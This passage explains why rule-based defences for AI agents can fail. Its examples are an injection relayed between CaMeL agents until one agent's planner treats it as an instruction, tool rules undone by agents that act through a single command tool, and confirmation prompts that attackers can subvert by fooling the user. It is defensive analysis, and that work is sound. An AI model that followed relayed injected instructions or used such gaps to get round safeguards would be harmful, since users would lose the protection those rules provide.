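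Rules can fail if attackers find a route the rules don't cover. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes agents that each use CaMeL and pass messages to one another. One agent treats an injection as untrusted data but passes it to another agent, whose planning model reads it as an instruction. A rule about which tools an agent may use also prevents very little if the agent does everything through one tool. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind, which read files, install software and contact other services by typing commands into a computer. A useful rule for such an agent would have to distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones.

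Some jobs require an agent to act on what strangers write. If a user asks an agent to add meeting requests from their email to a calendar, the agent can't do the job if a rule makes it ignore the email. The system can ask the user to confirm each action, but then an attacker can try to fool the user.

Rules that restrict a system's actions don't prevent harm from the text it writes, such as a misleading summary or instructions for making a chemical weapon. A chatbot that only answers questions has no actions to restrict, so its developer still has to rely on the main model's refusals and on detectors.
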